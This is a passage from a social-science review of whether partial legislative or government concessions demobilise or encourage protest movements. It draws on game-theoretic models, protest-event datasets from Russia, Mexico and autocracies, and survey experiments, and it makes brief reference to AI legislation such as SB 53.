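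| 0.4 | Accept in any case | 17% | 50% |
| 0.6 | Accept in any case | Accept in any case | 25% |

A coalition can therefore split even if its members agree about every probability. Suppose they all think that refusing a partial law gives them a 50% chance of winning everything, and that accepting it leaves a 20% chance of winning the rest. If a full win is worth 1, moderates who value the partial law at 0.6 should accept it. Radicals who value it at 0.2 should refuse, because they would need at least a 37.5% chance of winning the rest to justify accepting.

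Distrust makes holding out more attractive. If a movement thinks there is a one-in-four chance that officials will never enforce a law worth 0.4, the law is worth only 0.3 to it on average. To justify accepting the law, the movement's chance of still winning everything later must then be at least about 29%, instead of 17%.

A deadline can favour either accepting or refusing a partial law. Suppose a sympathetic governor is about to leave office, which cuts the chance of winning everything after a refusal from 50% to 35%. The movement should then accept the partial law, even if it will never win anything more, because the partial law is worth 0.4 and refusing has an expected value of only 0.35.

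Suppose instead that the full law is useful only if it passes before a certain date, and that half of the victories that might follow acceptance would come too late. Accepting is then worth 0.4 + 0.3*p*, and the movement needs a 33% chance of eventually winning the rest. If the partial law is also worth nothing unless the rest follows in time, accepting is better only if the chance of completing the law before the date is above 50%. Advocates face such a deadline if they expect AI to become dangerous within a few years and think that disclosure alone would not prevent this.

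Accepting a partial law may change the chance of winning the rest, which this section has so far treated as independent of that law. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) recount that TheClean.org, a grassroots coalition for renewable energy, opposed an American climate bill in 2009 that would have created a cap-and-trade system. The coalition feared that the public would see the bill as a victory and think the problem solved. Buisseret and Bernhardt also cite Gupta's argument that small victories can weaken a movement because supporters see less need for further activism.

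In the first calculation, a 30% chance of winning the rest makes accepting worth 0.58, which is better than refusing. If accepting lowers that chance to 10%, it is worth only 0.46, and the movement should refuse. TheClean.org's position therefore does not necessarily mean that it saw no value in the bill. However, refusing makes sense only if it has a decent chance of leading to something better, and a movement that overestimates this chance may end up with no law at all.

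### Small reforms that limit later ones

Buisseret and Bernhardt examine the same problem from the agenda-setter's position. In their model, a proposer, such as a president, offers a policy, and a veto player, such as the decisive legislator, accepts or rejects it. An accepted policy stays in force until another replaces it. An election may then change the proposer, the veto player or both, and the process repeats once.

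The veto player accepts any proposal at least as close to her preferred policy as the existing one. If the existing policy is at *s* and she prefers *r*, a proposer can therefore move policy as far as 2*r* − *s*, which is as far from *r* as *s* is, but on the other side. The more she dislikes the existing policy, the further from *r* she will go to replace it.

Suppose 0 stands for the present law and higher numbers for stricter rules. Today's decisive legislator prefers 25, and everybody expects next year's to prefer 50. Reformers who control the agenda could get a law of 50 today, but next year's legislator would then have the law she wants and would accept nothing stricter. If the reformers wait, they can offer her a choice between 0 and 100, and she will accept 100 because it is no further from 50 than 0 is. Waiting means a year without a new law, but the law they eventually get may be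 twice as strict.

An opponent of regulation who expects the same election has a reason to legislate now. If the opponent passes a law of 20 today, the strictest law that next year's legislator will accept falls from 100 to 80. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that an opponent of reform may propose more reform than a reformer would. This happens when reformers will probably control both the agenda and the veto after the election, and the opponent cares enough about the outcome after the election.

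If the next proposer and veto player are unlikely to agree on any change, reformers should get as much as they can now, because whatever passes will probably remain. If opponents of reform may win both positions, reformers have a reason for restraint. For example, a future legislator who prefers 0 would accept a cut from 50 to −50, which is looser than the law before the reform began, but from 20 she would go no lower than −20. This assumes she dislikes rules that are too loose as much as rules that are too strict by the same amount.

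Buisseret and Bernhardt draw examples from British constitutional history. A Conservative government extended the vote to part of the working class in 1867, and the historian G. D. H. Cole argued that this postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1958 another Conservative government allowed the appointment of life peers to the House of Lords, despite bitter opposition from Labour, which wanted more fundamental change. Labour's own attempt to reform the Lords failed in 1969, partly because members of its left wing feared that a reformed chamber would seem more legitimate and last longer.

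These cases show that some politicians reason this way, but Buisseret and Bernhardt chose them as illustrations and did not compare them with cases where a small reform led quickly to a larger one. The law of 1867 also fits an opposite account. Kishishita and colleagues list it among the steps towards full democracy and ask why leaders started down a path that ended their privileges. Both accounts can be accurate, since a concession may delay a demand without ending it.

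The model also implies that proposers should hold back more as an election approaches, because they will soon have another opportunity to change the law. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that between 1974 and 2013, members of the US Congress introduced 35% of each two-year session's bills in the first four months and almost 70% in the first year. This supports the model only weakly, since sponsors would want to start early anyway to give their bills time to pass.

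### Why radicals may come to lead

The accept-or-hold-out calculation treats a movement as one decision-maker, but leaders often want more than their followers do and know more about the situation. *Radicalism in Mass Movements* (Chen and Suen 2019) models followers who are aware of both differences. More people will join a protest if they think conditions are severe, so a leader with radical preferences is tempted to exaggerate. Followers know this, so they judge how bad conditions are from the size of the demand rather than from what the leader says. Only a demand that would be unattractive to a leader who was exaggerating can convince them.

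In this illustration, existing policy is at 0, and a radical leader's ideal policy is 7 if problems are mild and 12 if they are severe. The closer a reform brings policy to this ideal, the more the leader gains.

| Demand | Chance of success | Expected gain if problems are mild | Expected gain if problems are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, which followers take as a sign of mild problems | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
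| 8, if followers believed that problems were severe | 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10, if followers believed that problems were severe | 35% | 1.4 | 3.5 |

When problems are severe, the leader would do best to demand 8. But a leader facing mild problems would also prefer 8 to 5, so a demand for 8 doesn't convince followers that problems are severe. A demand for 10 does, because a leader facing mild problems would do better by asking for 5. The leader therefore asks for 10, and the chance of success is 35% instead of 50%. Moderate leaders don't have this difficulty because they wouldn't want a large reform when problems are mild, so followers have no reason to suspect them of bluffing.

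Chen and Suen then let people choose whether to lead. Extreme demands put off the most moderate leaders, who dislike the agenda and see that it is less likely to succeed. Once they drop out, the remaining leaders are more radical on average and demand still more, which may put off others. The group of leaders eventually stabilizes, but it is more radical than it would have been if followers had known the facts.

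Their main example is Occupy Central, a campaign for democratic elections in Hong Kong. Its founders planned to block streets for a weekend. Student leaders took over, protesters paralysed traffic in parts of the city for 77 days, and the electoral system stayed much as it was. The model is only one possible explanation, because the police's use of tear gas on protesters also helped set off the larger occupation. Radicals also do not always end up in charge. Political Science Now's *Between Radicalism and Moderation* notes that in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, local leaders called for a structural overhaul in some places and incremental changes in others.

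In Chen and Suen's model, existing policy stays fixed while the movement makes its demand, so they don't consider a government that concedes part of that demand. But their reasoning suggests that a partial concession, by bringing policy closer to what moderates want, might leave them with less to gain from further success and less reason to take on the burden of leading. If they step down, the movement's demands may become more radical despite the concession.

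### Which assumptions decide the outcome

When moderates leave in de Vogel and Sun's model, the protest collapses because it needs a large number of people. In this extension of Chen and Suen's model, moderates also leave, and the remaining leaders ask for more. A movement can become smaller and more demanding at the same time. Which change matters more depends on whether its influence comes mainly from numbers, as in a street protest, or from actions a small group can take alone, such as filing a lawsuit.

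A concession can also offset the division it causes by giving protesters information about the government. Suppose a weak government would keep its promise if at least 50 protesters remained, while a strong one would do so only if at least 60 did. If the concession sends 45 of the 100 protesters home, the remaining 55 can enforce the promise against a weak government but not a strong one. They might give up if they still thought the government only 30% likely to be weak, but they may well stay if the concession has raised that probability to 63%, as in the first calculation.

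The models also differ in how long a concession lasts. In De Vogel and Sun's model, the ruler faces little penalty for breaking a promise once the protesters have gone, so they have to stay mobilised to get anything. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a policy remains in force until another replaces it, so a movement can keep what it won while it decides whether to continue. Newsom's commitment in his 2024 veto message to keep working on AI legislation was a promise of the first kind. SB 53 is closer to the second, although its value depends on enforcement and on whether Congress overrides it.

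## Protest records and natural experiments

Game theory can explain why a concession might increase protest or reduce it, so researchers have used protest records to see which happens more often. The broadest study, by Leuschner and Hellmeier, found more protests in the week after a concession. Research on Russian peasants found a much larger rise that lasted two years after the emancipation of 1861. Studies of other movements found that concessions increased protest in Iran, kept it from spreading in Kyrgyzstan and had no clear effect in Mexico.

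### Protest in 18 autocracies

Leuschner and Hellmeier started with NAVCO 3, a dataset of events in selected protest campaigns in 26 countries. They kept only demonstrations, sit-ins and similar events that activists aimed at an autocratic government. This left 2,587 events in 18 countries between 1991 and 2012, with the highest numbers during the Arab uprisings of 2011 and 2012.

They then placed each event in a square on a map grid and grouped the events into episodes. An episode continues as long as another protest takes place in the same square within seven days. If people demonstrated in one city on 1, 5, 11 and 25 March, the first three demonstrations would form one episode and the fourth would start another. This method produced 1,194 episodes, averaging about two events each.

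They chose seven days because many protests recur weekly, such as those after Friday prayers in the Arab world. They didn't use the protesters' identities or demands to define episodes, because activists under autocracy often hide who they are, and demands can change during a protest. The drawback is that an episode may combine unrelated protests in the same place.

The main analysis relates the number of concessions in a week of protest to the number of protests in the same square over the following week. It adjusts for crowd size, violence by either side, the protesters' demands, and fixed differences between places and between years. Each concession was associated with a 40% higher rate of protest in the following week.

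The absolute numbers are small. In the simplest version of the model, which makes no adjustments, the expected number of protests in the following week is 0.27 without a concession and 0.41 after one concession, a rise of about 53%. Most protests were therefore not followed by another within a week, even when the government had conceded something.

Because strong protests are more likely to win concessions, Leuschner and Hellmeier also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in protest after an episode's first concession with the change over the same period in episodes without one. The first concession was associated with 1.04 extra protests a week. Controlling for the protest's characteristics and earlier course reduced this to 0.38 (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.79), which is significant at the 10% level but not at the more usual 5% level. The drop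 of almost two-thirds suggests that much of the original difference came from the kind of protest that wins concessions. The analysis also can't completely rule out that governments concede because they expect a protest to last.

The main result held under many changes of method, including longer gaps between events and whole countries instead of grid squares. It lost significance with both whole countries and gaps of up to 29 days, though at that scale an episode probably includes many unrelated protests.

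### What counted as a concession

The 40% figure depends on the study's broad definition of "concession", which includes neutral responses such as calling in a third party. These were the most common kind, and full accommodation was rare. Calling in a mediator gives protesters nothing they asked for except perhaps a hearing, so it would be unsurprising if they carried on. Leuschner and Hellmeier tried to estimate the effect of each kind of response separately, but only the neutral ones were common enough to give precise results. Their study is therefore better evidence that gestures fail to end protests than that partial reforms fail to end them.

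The events without a concession are also a mixed group, because for many of them the dataset records no government response. This could mean the government did nothing or that nobody reported what it did. If journalists report both concessions and later protests more fully in places they already follow closely, the two will appear together in the data even if neither causes the other. Governments also choose which demands to meet. *Dynamics of political protests* found that states tended to respond with coercion to demands that would require them to give up a lot, so such datasets probably overrepresent concessions that required little.

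The study measures the number of protests, which can rise while a movement loses people. If two marches of 500 people follow one march of 50,000, the number of protests doubles while total attendance falls from 50,000 to 1,000. The result could therefore fit de Vogel and Sun's model, in which moderates leave after a promise, if those who remain protest more often.

Looking only one week ahead can also miss a delayed reaction, since protesters may go home and return months later when they find that officials have done nothing. In *The Demobilization of Protest Campaigns*, Demirel-Pegg distinguishes a lull from the end of a campaign, using the example of El Salvador, where protests subsided for several years in the mid-1970s under severe repression and then resumed. Leuschner and Hellmeier themselves suggest that concessions might increase protest in the short term but still prevent a revolution.

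They also looked for signs of their proposed mechanism, that protesters' demands under autocracy change too fast for a government to satisfy. Protesters made more varied and changeable demands in weeks when the government made a concession. But the demands and the concession are from the same week, so this doesn't show which came first.

### The Zapatista protests

The Zapatistas, an Indigenous rebel army in the southern Mexican state of Chiapas, rose against the government on 1 January 1994. The government declared a ceasefire twelve days later, and for almost a decade sympathisers and supporting villages protested while the two sides negotiated on and off. Inclán (2009), in *Threats and Partial Concessions in the Exhaustion of the Zapatista Wave*, counted 1,491 protests and examined how their number changed one week and six weeks after a concession. She defined concessions as amnesties,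 releases of prisoners, changes of officials and promises to respond to the movement's demands.

In this working paper, concessions made without repressive threats roughly halved the rate of protest after one week but tripled it after six. The one-week result alone would suggest that concessions calmed the movement. However, the six-week estimate was only 1.6 times its standard error, and both results probably looked more certain than they were because the paper used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. The Zapatista protest counts varied far more than that. They averaged 2.86 a week, but there were no protests in 211 of the 520 weeks and 126 in the busiest one.

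The published version, Inclán's *Repressive Threats, Procedural Concessions, and the Zapatista Cycle of Protests, 1994—2003* (2009), uses a negative binomial model, which allows for such uneven counts. Neither the immediate nor the delayed effect of concessions was significant, and the delayed effect was negative instead of positive. The Zapatista data therefore do not clearly support the idea that concessions increase protest.

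In February 1996 the Mexican government and the Zapatistas signed the San Andrés Accords on Indigenous rights and culture. This concession gave protesters a specific promise to hold the government to. The government refused to recognise the accords that September, and recognition became the central demand of later demonstrations in support of the movement. In 2001 an Indigenous rights bill became law, but the Zapatistas considered it a diluted version of the accords and felt betrayed by the government. Talks never resumed, and in 2003 the Zapatistas set up their own local governments and the wave of protest ended.

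Demirel-Pegg cites this as a case in which minor concessions exhausted a movement by prolonging negotiations. The decline in protest may have had other causes. Protest had already dropped sharply after December 1997, when anti-Zapatista villagers killed 45 sympathisers in Acteal, and the army had spent years adding positions in the region. Protests stopped even though the movement had rejected the government's offer, so a low count in 2004 would not have meant that the movement was satisfied.

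Concessions can also affect a movement's opponents. *Zapatista and counter-Zapatista protests* reports that protests by each side led to more protests by the other. If a concession angers opponents enough that they protest, the movement may protest more in response. A researcher who counts only the movement's protests would miss the opponents' role in that increase.

### Iran, Kyrgyzstan and divided movements

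According to Inclán's summary, Karen Rasler found in a 1996 study of the Iranian revolution that concessions increased later protest, as did an inconsistent mixture of concessions and repression. Repression alone reduced protest at first but increased it after a 40-day mourning period, partly because protest spread to other cities. Mark Lichbach had suggested in 1987 that a mixture is particularly likely to backfire, because concessions encourage people while repression angers them.

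This evidence comes from one uprising that ended in revolution. As the Shah's position weakened, he had more reason to make concessions and his opponents had more reason to protest, so concessions and protests would have risen together. Sabine Carey's 2006 study found that protest and repression provoke each other. That is another reason to track both sides over time, but the study concerns repression and does not establish what concessions do.

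Hummel (2019) found that concessions in Kyrgyzstan prevented protest from spreading even when they were unrelated to the original issue. Such concessions might calm people without confirming that a particular demand was justified or that protesting for it had worked. Hummel's result and Leuschner and Hellmeier's could both be correct, because Hummel looked at whether protest spread, while Leuschner and Hellmeier measured further protest in the same place.

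In Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's 2011 study of separatist movements, internally divided movements were more likely to win concessions but also tended to react more violently to them. Factions that compete for supporters might have become violent anyway, so some of the violence after a concession may be due to the movement's divisions rather than to the concession.

A concession may also succeed in one respect and fail in another. According to research by Woo and Conrad, cited by Leuschner and Hellmeier, autocrats who create democratic institutions face a higher risk of mass mobilisation but a lower risk of a coup. A ruler who fears a coup more than protest could reasonably accept that trade-off. Doing nothing is also risky. A study of Egypt under Hosni Mubarak found that people may protest more if they take the government's silence as contempt.

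### The emancipation of Russia's serfs

The strongest causal evidence on disappointing reforms comes from Russia, where Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 partly because he feared a peasant revolution. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) tests whether the reform made peasants less likely to rebel.

The emancipation was a partial concession that gave neither its liberal supporters nor the defenders of serfdom what they wanted. Serfs gained personal freedom immediately. They could buy their houses and gardens, but the much larger fields they farmed remained under the landlord's control unless he agreed to sell. Peasants who bought this land had to repay the state over 49 years. Landlords drew up the charters that set out each estate's land allotments and dues. In early 1863, about half of the 73,195 charters in force lacked peasants' signatures.

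Slightly less than half of Russia's peasants lived on land owned by the state or the royal family, and the reform of 1861 did not directly affect them. Finkel and colleagues compared changes in unrest among the serfs with changes among these other peasants. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as an economic shock, would cancel out. They drew 3,615 events in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle of peasant unrest that Soviet historians had compiled from archives and earlier studies.

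The table shows how the estimated rate of unrest in each group changed from its level before emancipation. "Refusals" include refusing to work for the landlord, pay dues or accept the terms of liberation.

| Group and type of unrest | 1861–1862 | 1863–1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Serfs and former serfs, refusals | +720% | −21% |
| Other peasants, refusals | −39% (not significant) | +81% |
| Serfs and former serfs, theft and violence | +315% | −28% |
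| Other peasants, theft and violence | −44% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) |

Among serfs, there were more than eight extra refusals per province each year in 1861 and 1862. The later 81% rise among the other peasants amounted to only about one extra refusal per province every 11 years, because they had seldom refused before.

The chronicle contains about 11 times as many events involving serfs as events involving other peasants, so officials may have been more likely to record unrest on private estates, especially after 1861, when new arbitrators began to settle disputes over the reform. To check this, Finkel and colleagues used only one archive, mostly political police records, and found a smaller but still large increase of about 3.3 refusals per province each year. Unrest had also grown after the Crimean War ended in 1856. Comparing 1861 and 1862 only with the previous three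 years reduced the estimate by about 20%.

The chronicle gives a cause for 57% of the events. Of the 387 serf disturbances over liberation, 350 arose from dissatisfaction with its terms. Many peasants refused to believe that the tsar's manifesto was genuine, and some expected a "second liberation" to follow. Finkel and Gehlbach describe the promise of reform as an implicit contract against which people measure what officials deliver. The San Andrés Accords seem to have had a similar effect in Chiapas.

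However, nobody measured how much the peasants' expectations had risen. Some may have rebelled because the reform left them with less land or with payments they could not afford, which would have angered them whatever they had expected. The comparison also cannot show whether a more generous reform, such as giving peasants their land free, would have kept them quiet or led them to ask for more.

Refusals fell back after 1862, but the government had used more than 80 regiments to suppress the unrest, so the fall doesn't show that the peasants had accepted the terms. Rebellions later in the 1860s were larger than those before emancipation, and the government was more likely to send troops in response.

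In *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, Finkel and Gehlbach give further examples of unrest among the people a reform was meant to help. These include the French countryside after the abolition of feudalism and the Ottoman Empire after the end of tax farming (the sale of the right to collect taxes). The cases suggest that Russia was not unique, but a list of reforms that led to unrest can't show how many reforms did not.

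### Hong Kong and Morocco

In Hong Kong in 2019, protests continued after the government withdrew the extradition bill, and fear that the bill would return only partly explains why. The movement had organised without leaders after the authorities cracked down on activists from the 2014 protests, so officials struggled to find anyone who could negotiate a settlement on its behalf. By the time of the withdrawal, the bill was also only one of five demands. Many protesters would have had reasons to keep protesting even if they had trusted the government completely, so it is hard to tell how much of the continued protest was due to distrust.

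In Morocco in 2011, King Mohammed VI responded to the February 20 movement's protests by promising constitutional reform, and voters approved a new constitution that July. Badran and De Vogel and Sun argue that the reforms helped divide the movement.

Trust may explain the different outcomes, but the two concessions also differed in content. Morocco's king offered something new, which some of his opponents could regard as progress. Hong Kong's government removed a threat, leaving people roughly where they had been before the bill. Two cases can't show whether trust or the content of the offer mattered more.

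Governments can divide a movement by winning over its radicals rather than its moderates. Demirel-Pegg describes how Nigeria's authoritarian government ended a campaign against oil production in the Ogoni region by offering money and political benefits to the radicals while continuing to repress the moderates. The people most committed to a campaign may still accept an offer if it benefits them personally.

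### Concessions that governments later reverse

Some governments make concessions they intend to reverse. *Buying Time* examines this tactic using subsidy reforms in Jordan and Egypt and a nationally representative survey experiment. It concludes that temporary concessions calm unrest even when people doubt the concessions will last. According to the paper, governments choose this tactic when repression would be too damaging and ignoring the protests would risk escalation.

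This seems to contradict Leuschner and Hellmeier, who expect distrust of the government to keep people on the streets because restarting a protest is harder than continuing one. But each protester has a reason to leave. Someone who expects the price of bread to rise again may want the crowd to stay, yet her own presence makes little difference, and staying becomes riskier and less useful as others go home. Distrust may therefore keep a protest alive only if enough people can agree to stay.

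The type of concession could also explain the different results. A restored subsidy saves households money immediately, while a call for mediation gives them nothing tangible. Protesters who go home after winning back a subsidy may be responding sensibly to the benefit, even if they suspect it won't last.

Reversals also create a problem for event datasets. If a government cancels a price rise and reintroduces it six months later, a record of the week of the protest may show that the government fully accommodated the demand, while a record of the whole year would show only a delay.

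### From autocracies to democracies

Courts and elections weaken some of the reasons protest might continue after a concession. A court can order a government to obey a law it would prefer to ignore, and voters can remove politicians who break their promises. Democracies also tend to have independent organisations that can agree on demands and negotiate over them. But protesters anywhere can learn from a concession that protest works. Leuschner and Hellmeier accept that similar dynamics can occur in democracies, though they expect them to be much weaker.

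They found no evidence that the effect of concessions varied between types of autocracy. If people kept protesting mainly because they doubted the promises, one might expect a larger effect where rulers face fewer constraints. But with so few substantial concessions in the data, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Mexico was becoming more democratic during the Zapatista protests, which makes it a useful intermediate case. In Inclán's working paper, more competitive local elections were associated with fewer protests six weeks later. This estimate came from the same Poisson model that probably exaggerated the certainty of the results on concessions, and it is weak evidence about timing because local elections took place only every three years. Inclán also describes Jack Goldstone and Charles Tilly's argument that governments in established democracies are more likely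 to respond to protest with concessions, and that these concessions help reduce protest.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward gave a less favourable account of how concessions reduce protest. As Demirel-Pegg summarises it, politicians who need votes offer concessions and draw a movement into more organised forms of politics. Its leaders then spend their time raising money and running their organisations, and lose touch with the people who protested. The campaign weakens even if its supporters remain dissatisfied.

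A study by Simon Gren and Leuschner, part of Leuschner's thesis, provides some direct evidence from an established democracy. It found that Swedish voters do not reward politicians for withdrawing an unpopular policy in response to opposition. This gives politicians less reason to back down, but it leaves open how the protesters themselves would react. Leuschner's experiments with politicians also found that they were more willing to concede to protesters whose policy preferences they shared. A movement that wins a concession in a democracy may therefore already have allies in office, who could help it win more later even if the concession itself encouraged no one.

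Protest counts also measure a movement's activity less accurately when the movement has other ways to press its demands. After a partial win, a campaign in a democracy can take the government to court, support a candidate or collect signatures for a ballot measure. If it stopped marching to do any of these, an event dataset would show a fall in protest, even though the campaign might be spending more money and demanding more than before.

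## Experiments and panel studies of people whose demands were partly met

Researchers can use survey experiments and panel studies, which question the same people more than once, to ask why people return to protest or stay home after a concession. Protest counts only show how often people gather. The answers so far suggest that a partial win both calms and encourages people. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether they feel the victory is theirs.

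### An experiment in Argentina

*The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026), an article in the International Political Science Review, reports an online experiment from March 2024 in which 2,427 people in Argentina read about an imaginary protest against a bill. A control group read only the basic story. The other participants also read that the government had either ignored, partly accommodated or fully accommodated the protesters. The story did not say what the bill would do, because a plan to raise the retirement age, for example, would matter more to a 40-year-old office worker than to a 19-year-old student.

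Participants then rated their emotions from 1 to 5 and their likelihood of joining the next round of the protest from 1 to 7. The anger score was the average of their ratings for anger, hatred, bitterness and resentment.

The article defines partial accommodation as a government's agreement to meet protesters and negotiate. The government may grant some demands but still reject most. This is mainly a procedural concession, closer to SB 53's instruction to seek outside input than to a new law.

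The table shows how each response changed the answers compared with the control group. The direct effect is the part of that change that remains after accounting for the emotion in question.

| Government response | Anger | Hope | Willingness to protest, through emotions | Direct effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Fell | Fell | Fell, through both | Not significant |
| Partial accommodation | Fell | No significant change | Fell, through anger | Rose |
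| Full accommodation | Fell | No significant change | Fell, through anger | Not significant |

Partial accommodation therefore reduced willingness to protest by lowering anger, but also increased it directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lowers anger by 0.5 points and that each point of anger adds 0.4 points to willingness. Lower anger then reduces willingness by 0.2 points. If the direct effect is 0.3 points, meaning that people who read about the offer are that much more willing to protest than equally angry people in the control group, willingness rises by 0.1 points overall. If the direct effect were only 0.1 points, willingness would fall by 0.1 points.

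The article concludes that accommodation reduces mobilisation mainly by reducing anger, but for partial accommodation that is only one of the two effects. The written results do not give the combined effect, so they do not establish whether an offer of talks made people more or less willing to protest overall.

### What random assignment leaves open

The experiment randomly assigned the story each participant read, so it gives good evidence that partial accommodation lowered anger. But anger itself was not randomly assigned, and people who follow politics closely may be both angrier about a bad bill and readier to protest for other reasons. *The forgotten protest dynamics* acknowledges that the design therefore can't show that anger caused the willingness to protest.

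This also changes the estimate of the direct effect, because researchers calculate it by subtracting the effect through anger from the total. Suppose a concession lowers anger by 0.5 points and willingness by 0.1 points in total. If each point of anger adds 0.4 points to willingness, the effect through anger is −0.2 and the direct effect is +0.1. But if half of that 0.4 comes from an interest in politics, each point of anger adds only 0.2, so the effect through anger is −0.1 and the direct effect is zero. The total is the same in both cases, so it would be the most useful number for anyone deciding whether to make a concession.

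If the direct effect is real, the offer may have persuaded people that protesting works, which would fit the bargaining models in which a concession makes a government look weak. The article had predicted that hope would produce such an effect, but hope did not rise. The article suggests that partial concessions send mixed signals about whether more will follow. They may also divide people into those who now want more and those who think they have enough. Average hope could stay the same if some participants became more hopeful and others less.

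The article also tested the opposite prediction, that partial accommodation would reduce protest by reducing anger. Because it had a hypothesis for each direction, the result for anger is less impressive than a single successful prediction would have been. Onursal's conference abstract, *Emotional Protester Perspective*, had proposed a similar experiment in the United States and Argentina. Onursal expected ignored protesters to become angry and keep protesting, and partly accommodated ones to keep protesting out of joy. In Argentina, being ignored lowered anger instead.

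That result is surprising, because the story described the government's attitude in dismissive terms meant to provoke anger. The earlier research on Egypt also suggested that people protest more when they take official silence as contempt. The article's explanation is that a government that does nothing gives people no visible opponent to be angry at. However, the three stories about government responses also said that the police had not intervened. Unless the control group read the same thing, this could have lowered anger in the three groups that read them.

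The article compares each response with the control story instead of with the other responses, so it doesn't directly show whether talks calm people more than silence does, which a government that has already ruled out full accommodation would want to know. Talks and silence both lowered anger, and silence also lowered hope, so a government that only wanted fewer protesters might do just as well by saying nothing.

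An offer of talks could reduce anger even if people expect nothing from it. Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) describe research in which people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it gives them. Fair treatment shows people that the authority respects them, and those who feel respected are more likely to accept its policies. An invitation might therefore calm protesters because it is polite, but that effect may not last once officials have held the meeting and changed nothing.

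### A victory and a defeat in Germany

The German state of Hesse introduced university tuition fees in October 2006, after a court overturned a national ban on them. Students demonstrated, and some blocked highways or damaged property. Tausch and Becker (2013), in *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action*, surveyed students there during a lawsuit against the fees, and again after the dispute had produced both a success and a failure.

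The students won their main demand when a centre-left government replaced a conservative one and abolished the fees. Soon afterwards, the lawsuit failed when the court ruled that fees were constitutional, so a later government could bring them back.

Tausch and Becker asked how proud students were of the abolition and how angry they were about the ruling. The two emotions worked differently:

- Students who felt more pride were more likely to believe that the student movement could achieve its goals, and those who believed this were more willing to take further action.
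- Students who felt more anger about the ruling were more willing to take further action, whether or not they thought the movement effective.

Both results hold after adjusting for students' willingness to act at the first survey, and the result for pride also adjusts for how effective they thought the movement was at that time. Students who identified more strongly with the movement felt more of both emotions. Those who had initially thought the movement effective were angrier about the ruling, perhaps because they had expected to win.

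In a later review, *A dynamic model of engagement in normative and non-normative collective action*, Becker and Tausch report that 189 students agreed to take part in the study's second survey and 98 completed it. They found no systematic differences between those who completed it and those who didn't, but 98 people are too few to rule out modest differences.

A bigger limitation is that every student experienced both the success and the failure. The study can show that prouder or angrier students were more willing to act than others, but not whether the mixed result made students more or less willing on average. Students also reported their emotions and intentions in the same survey, so those who had already decided to keep campaigning might have felt angrier about the ruling as a result.

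Both the Argentine and German studies found that angrier people were more willing to protest, but their findings on positive emotions after a gain differed. In Argentina, neither partial nor full accommodation raised hope, while in Germany, pride in the abolition of fees was linked to further action. One likely reason is that people feel pride in something they helped to achieve. The German students could remember their own demonstrations, whereas the Argentines read about strangers in a fictional protest. German students who credited voters with abolishing the fees, however, would have had less reason to feel proud of the movement.

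### How protesting affects anger

Taking part in a protest can itself make people angrier. In one experiment, Becker, Tausch and Ulrich Wagner randomly assigned 101 students at a German university to five groups. One group read aloud an unfriendly note to the government of Hesse and blew a whistle as loudly as they could, for a recording the researchers said they would send to the government. Another did the same for a protest against a neighbouring city's council over a waste transfer station. Two groups only read about these protests, and the last neither protested nor read about them.

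Students in both active groups felt better about themselves afterwards. Only those who had protested against the state government became angrier with it, and this anger, not feeling better about themselves, explained why they were more willing to protest in future. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of these effects.

A concession might therefore reduce anger both by removing part of the grievance and by leading people to stop attending the demonstrations that kept them angry. The second effect could occur even if they thought the concession was worthless. It might explain why organisers worry about pausing protests during negotiations.

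Becker and Tausch conclude that whether a movement succeeds matters less than how its members respond to and describe the outcome. On this view, leaders who want to keep a campaign going after a partial win should take credit for what it won and stay angry about what it lost. Their studies make this plausible but did not test it by giving people different descriptions of the same result.

### Letting in a few

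Some partial concessions benefit only a few members of a group. A company might promote two women to a board of twenty, or a ministry might give one campaigner a seat on a committee. Psychologists call this tokenism. *Responding to tokenism*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, describes token systems as ones in which status depends partly on merit and partly on group membership.

Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam published the best-known experiments on tokenism in 1990. They proceeded in four steps:

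1. Participants started in a low-status group and took a test to try to enter a high-status one.
2. The researchers told them that they had not got in.
3. Participants learned how open the high-status group was to people like them. For some it was fully open, for others a quota limited entry, in one version to 2%, and for the rest it was completely closed.
4. They chose how to respond. They could accept the result, act alone, or try to organise others, and they could do so within the rules or by breaking them.

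Participants favoured disruptive collective action only when the high-status group was completely closed. Under the 2% quota, they still preferred to act alone, although almost nobody in their position could expect to benefit. Those who had nearly got in were more likely to protest on their own behalf, while those who had fallen far short were more likely to accept the result.

This is strong evidence that a very small concession can discourage collective protest, because the researchers decided at random who received it. Social identity theory, which explains behaviour through the groups people identify with, offers a reason. As Becker and Tausch explain it, people who believe they can move into a better-placed group tend to pursue their own advancement instead of trying to improve their current group's position.

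A later paper, *Success under tokenism*, studied the people who do get into the advantaged group. They recognised that the system was unjust to their old group, yet they behaved just like people who had succeeded under fair rules. They supported only those members of their old group who accepted their position or tried to advance individually within the rules. Participants who had to remain in the disadvantaged group preferred more drastic action.

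The paper's second experiment tested and ruled out three explanations for why successful tokens withheld their support: that they had stopped identifying with their old group, that they were following what they took to be the norms of their new one, and that they were protecting their personal benefits. An activist who joins a government committee and stops supporting protests may therefore not be acting out of self-interest, and may still think the protesters are right about the injustice.

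These experiments are most relevant to appointments, consultative seats and other benefits that go to individuals. A weak law that covers everyone equally gives nobody a way to advance alone, so the results may not apply to it. The participants also belonged to groups the researchers had just created. A real movement has friendships, a shared history and people whose job is to organise collective action, which could make members less likely to abandon collective action for a 2% chance of advancing alone.

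### Powerlessness and radical tactics

A concession that persuades people they can influence the authorities may affect which tactics they choose as well as whether they act. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining radical group behaviour*, tested the idea that people turn to radical tactics when they feel powerless. They distinguished normative action, which follows society's rules, from non-normative action, which breaks them. They also distinguished anger, which they expected to make people demand a change of course, from contempt, in which people give up on their opponents.

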